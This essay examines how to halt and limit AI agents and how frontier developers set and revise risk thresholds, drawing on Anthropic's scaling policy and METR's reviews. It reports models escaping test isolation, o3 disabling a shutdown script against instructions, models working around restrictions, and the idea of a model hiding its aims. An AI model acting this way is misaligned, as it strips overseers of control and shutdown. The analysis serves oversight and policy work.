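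A delay protects data only if somebody uses the time to check. The 48-hour wait that PocketOS's cloud host now applies to deletions would probably be enough for a company whose product had stopped working. But if a database stays in use until the moment of deletion, nothing looks wrong during the wait. Taking the database offline at once and keeping a copy for 48 hours would make the mistake obvious but cause an outage. A notice to the owner would be less disruptive but easier to overlook. A 48-hour delay would not have helped with the false police tip, because Anthropic took far longer to discover it.

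Isolation can fail unnoticed, as it did in the cybersecurity tests where Claude models broke into outside organisations. A simple precaution is to have a program inside the environment try to reach the internet before each run, and to cancel the run if the program connects.

Shutting an agent down should not depend on the agent's cooperation. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. That model is now old, but Anthropic's reports from 2026 also describe models that worked around restrictions. A dependable way to halt an agent is to cut off its network connection and login credentials from outside. This can still do damage if the agent is halfway through moving records between databases, so such changes should take effect either completely or not at all.

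An organisation can stop only the agents it controls. Reid and colleagues point out that it can no longer stop the whole system once its agents deal with those of other organisations. Stock exchanges can stop everyone's trading, but no equivalent body can stop all the agents on the open internet.

### Harms that fit within every cap

Some harms take only one action. A limit of one action an hour would still have allowed the deletion of PocketOS's database, and a rollback cannot make a key secret again once an attacker has it. An organisation can bar such actions or hold them until a person approves them, which is practical as long as the actions are rare.

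Any list of prohibited actions will have gaps, so it is safer to list what the agent may do and give it credentials for nothing else. An action that nobody foresaw will then fail. But the agent will often have to stop and ask for access it legitimately needs, and people who tire of these requests may grant too much.

Other harms build up from small steps. Limits on the total can catch these, but only if somebody has chosen the right thing to count. Money is easy to count, but loss of privacy is much harder. A cap on spending would not stop an agent from giving a thousand answers about a company's customers that are each harmless alone but together reveal who has a particular illness.

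A partial answer is to limit the total number of actions of any kind between reviews. If Cursor's browser-building fleet had to stop for a review after every 100,000 actions, it would stop about 14 times a day. Reviewers who sampled the actions each time would probably notice a common problem but usually miss a rare one.

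## Revising the risk thresholds set for frontier models

Caps and rollback limit what an agent can do inside one organisation. They would do little about a pandemic that somebody caused with a model's help, or about a model that sabotaged its successors' training. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) write separate policies for harms on this scale. As with a rule about refunds, people have to decide what counts as too risky and correct the definition when it is wrong, but here they can't wait for the harm to happen first.

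### A threshold, a test and safeguards

These policies usually start from a capability threshold, which describes something a model could do that would make a catastrophe much more likely. The company then needs a test, or at least an argument, to show whether its models have reached the threshold. If they have, certain safeguards apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow this broad pattern, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

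| Anthropic's threshold: models that could | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Block such help with classifiers, keep testing how easily users get around them, and protect the model from theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise governments |
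| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' capabilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI | Log all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, and test the models' behaviour systematically |

The tests have become less exact over time. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced what Kaplow would call a rule with a standard. It stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began requiring a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

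Safeguards can also fail even when the threshold is sound. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers were missing from those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its rating of the weapons risk.

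### Words that need judgement

Anthropic singles out AI research because faster progress there could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. The company will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if progress accelerates dramatically. For this, the company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", find it "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research", and think the trend likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

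Only "double" looks like a measurement, and its meaning depends on what the new rate is compared with. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Somebody has to decide when AI's help became significant and which abilities count towards the aggregate. "Expect" has no date or confidence level attached. "Plausible" requires little evidence, and "substantially" could mean 30% or 80%.

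The February version of Anthropic's policy described AI that could compress two years of earlier progress into one. According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress itself or the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant progress.

The two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. To double overall progress in this model, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly four to nine at first, and by perhaps ten after several months, as the easier discoveries run out. On much the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold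 much sooner under that reading.

In July, Anthropic changed the definition again to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress at its old rate. For example, if progress would have slowed by half without AI, keeping it at the old rate means AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The definition makes sense for detecting runaway improvement, but it is less suitable for detecting how far a company has come to depend on AI to do its research, which could be dangerous at any pace. Anthropic noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

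### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In February, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and wording, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

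Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered its models up to 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

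METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, and its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought the public report had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated the more recent pace, mainly using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores.

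| Estimate of how much faster progress had become | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same period, analysing the benchmarks in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same period, including other companies' models | 1.4 |

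Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

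The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far too small to detect when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Informed people therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't in July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public November report and concluded that it now had.

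Anthropic clarified in a 10 November filing for its planned sale of shares that it had determined the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the research is heading.

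A more precise threshold would not have helped much. If the policy had specified 2.0 and required an observed result, Anthropic still couldn't have measured the pace accurately enough and would have had to wait for more data. The vague word "expect" allowed it to decide earlier. But outsiders can't check the decision, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size and timing of the acceleration the company expects from them, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen.

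The decision came 118 days after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by that date, it made nearly eight months' worth of progress at the old pace in the almost four months before it said so. If it hadn't, there may have been no delay. There is some reason for concern, because the company added to the filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

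It is also unclear how much the decision changed. Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models. Much stronger measures, such as security against attackers backed by the most capable states, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". When crossing a threshold has few automatic consequences, a company has less reason to deny crossing it, but the threshold also provides less protection.

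### From "very low" to "low"

The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and that it was using a model internally that appeared more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

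In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

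They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. Such a rating may not stay correct for long if capabilities are improving at twice the old rate. Better safeguards would justify it for longer, provided they kept working against more capable models.

The two reviews also differed in access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had far more data for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

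### Correcting a definition before the harm

An airline can wait for several complaints before it corrects a compensation clause. But even one catastrophe is too many, so people have to revise the risk threshold using evidence other than a catastrophe itself.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that they are rare. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once a century. The models would have to stay much the same throughout, but companies replace them every few months.

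Companies therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable things they hope will change before the harm occurs. Benchmarks are the most common. They stop being useful once models solve nearly all the tasks, because a model slightly above the test's limit gets the same score as one far above it. The ai.rud.is account of the August report says this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, which left the company less confident in its rating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

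Forecasts don't have to wait for results, but they can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the prominent researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Smaller accidents also provide evidence. The cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to change its misalignment rating, although they were nowhere near a catastrophe. But such accidents help only with dangers that first appear in a mild form, and a capable model that hid its aims until it could succeed might give no such warning.

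Because all this evidence is uncertain, a company could act in stages. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might trigger weaker versions of the same safeguards. A threshold of 1.5, for instance, would have been at the bottom of METR's main interval, so METR could have been fairly confident that Anthropic had passed it. Even that conclusion could have been disputed because of the figure of 1.4, but a mistake would have had less serious consequences.

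Companies also need to be able to change the threshold itself, and critics worry that they will do so when it becomes inconvenient. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Anthropic's February rewrite, accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but replies that AI changes quickly and that a rigid commitment can bind a company to something that turns out to be bad for safety. Both points are sound. The July change illustrates the worry, because Anthropic excluded one way of meeting the research threshold a week before the date its August report covered. There is no evidence that this affected the result, but such changes would be easier to trust if an outside body approved them.

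### Revising sooner, with outside auditors

One response is to find and correct mistakes faster. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each can describe its models as they were 30 days earlier. Just before a new report appears, the public may be relying on information that is seven months old. If progress has doubled in pace, those seven months bring as much change as 14 months did before. The company also promises a separate analysis if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30-day deadline starts only when it notices them.

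To keep pace, reports would have to come twice as often, every six to 13 weeks. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, so reviews of that depth could hardly keep up if each one started from scratch. Evaluators who work inside the company all the time could keep up more easily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring them by law. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has already begun working with some.

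The American government has chosen voluntary outside checks. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

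METR's reviews show that outsiders can correct a company's account. They revealed that the public account gave "less than a factor of 2", while a factor above two was plausible in the private one. But Brinsa objects that the public got the verdict without the evidence behind it. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger if the subject is how to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That would be a sensible compromise, since legislators could examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

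Auditors under the accord may also be less independent than METR, because the companies they audit hire them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Anthropic's policy warns against reviewers whose revenue depends entirely on AI companies. Audits based on standards for internal controls can show that a company follows its procedures without showing that its thresholds are set correctly, much as Knight Capital's reviews missed the gaps in its controls.

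### Slowing the systems down

The other response is to slow the pace of change while people are still working out the rules. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

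The AI Futures Project (2026), a group of forecasters, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The postponement is short because smaller-scale research would continue during the delay and produce much of the same progress. This is a serious objection to the delay as a way of buying time for everyone else. It is a weaker objection to the delay as a way of making Anthropic's own model safer, because six weeks of security work could be valuable even if the capabilities arrive only two days later.

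The 14-day wait applies more directly to using AI to speed up AI research. If a company produced a new frontier model every three months, the wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for about 15% of the time before its successor arrived. Two weeks is probably long enough to run a planned set of tests but may be too short to find problems nobody is looking for, given that Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false police tip.

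A more general criticism, which Anthropic makes in its policy, is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic therefore distinguishes pacing within a company, which the company can do alone, from pacing across the field, which requires governments and companies to coordinate. Competition is a good reason to want common limits, but a weak reason to reject short delays, because they barely reduce a leading company's advantage.

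Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Such a law would apply to every company in the country, so much of the objection about competition would no longer apply. But regulators would need to measure how fast AI was improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. METR had 11 weeks of access to a single company and could only narrow the first figure to between 1.5 and 2.8. It described its estimate of the second as a guess.
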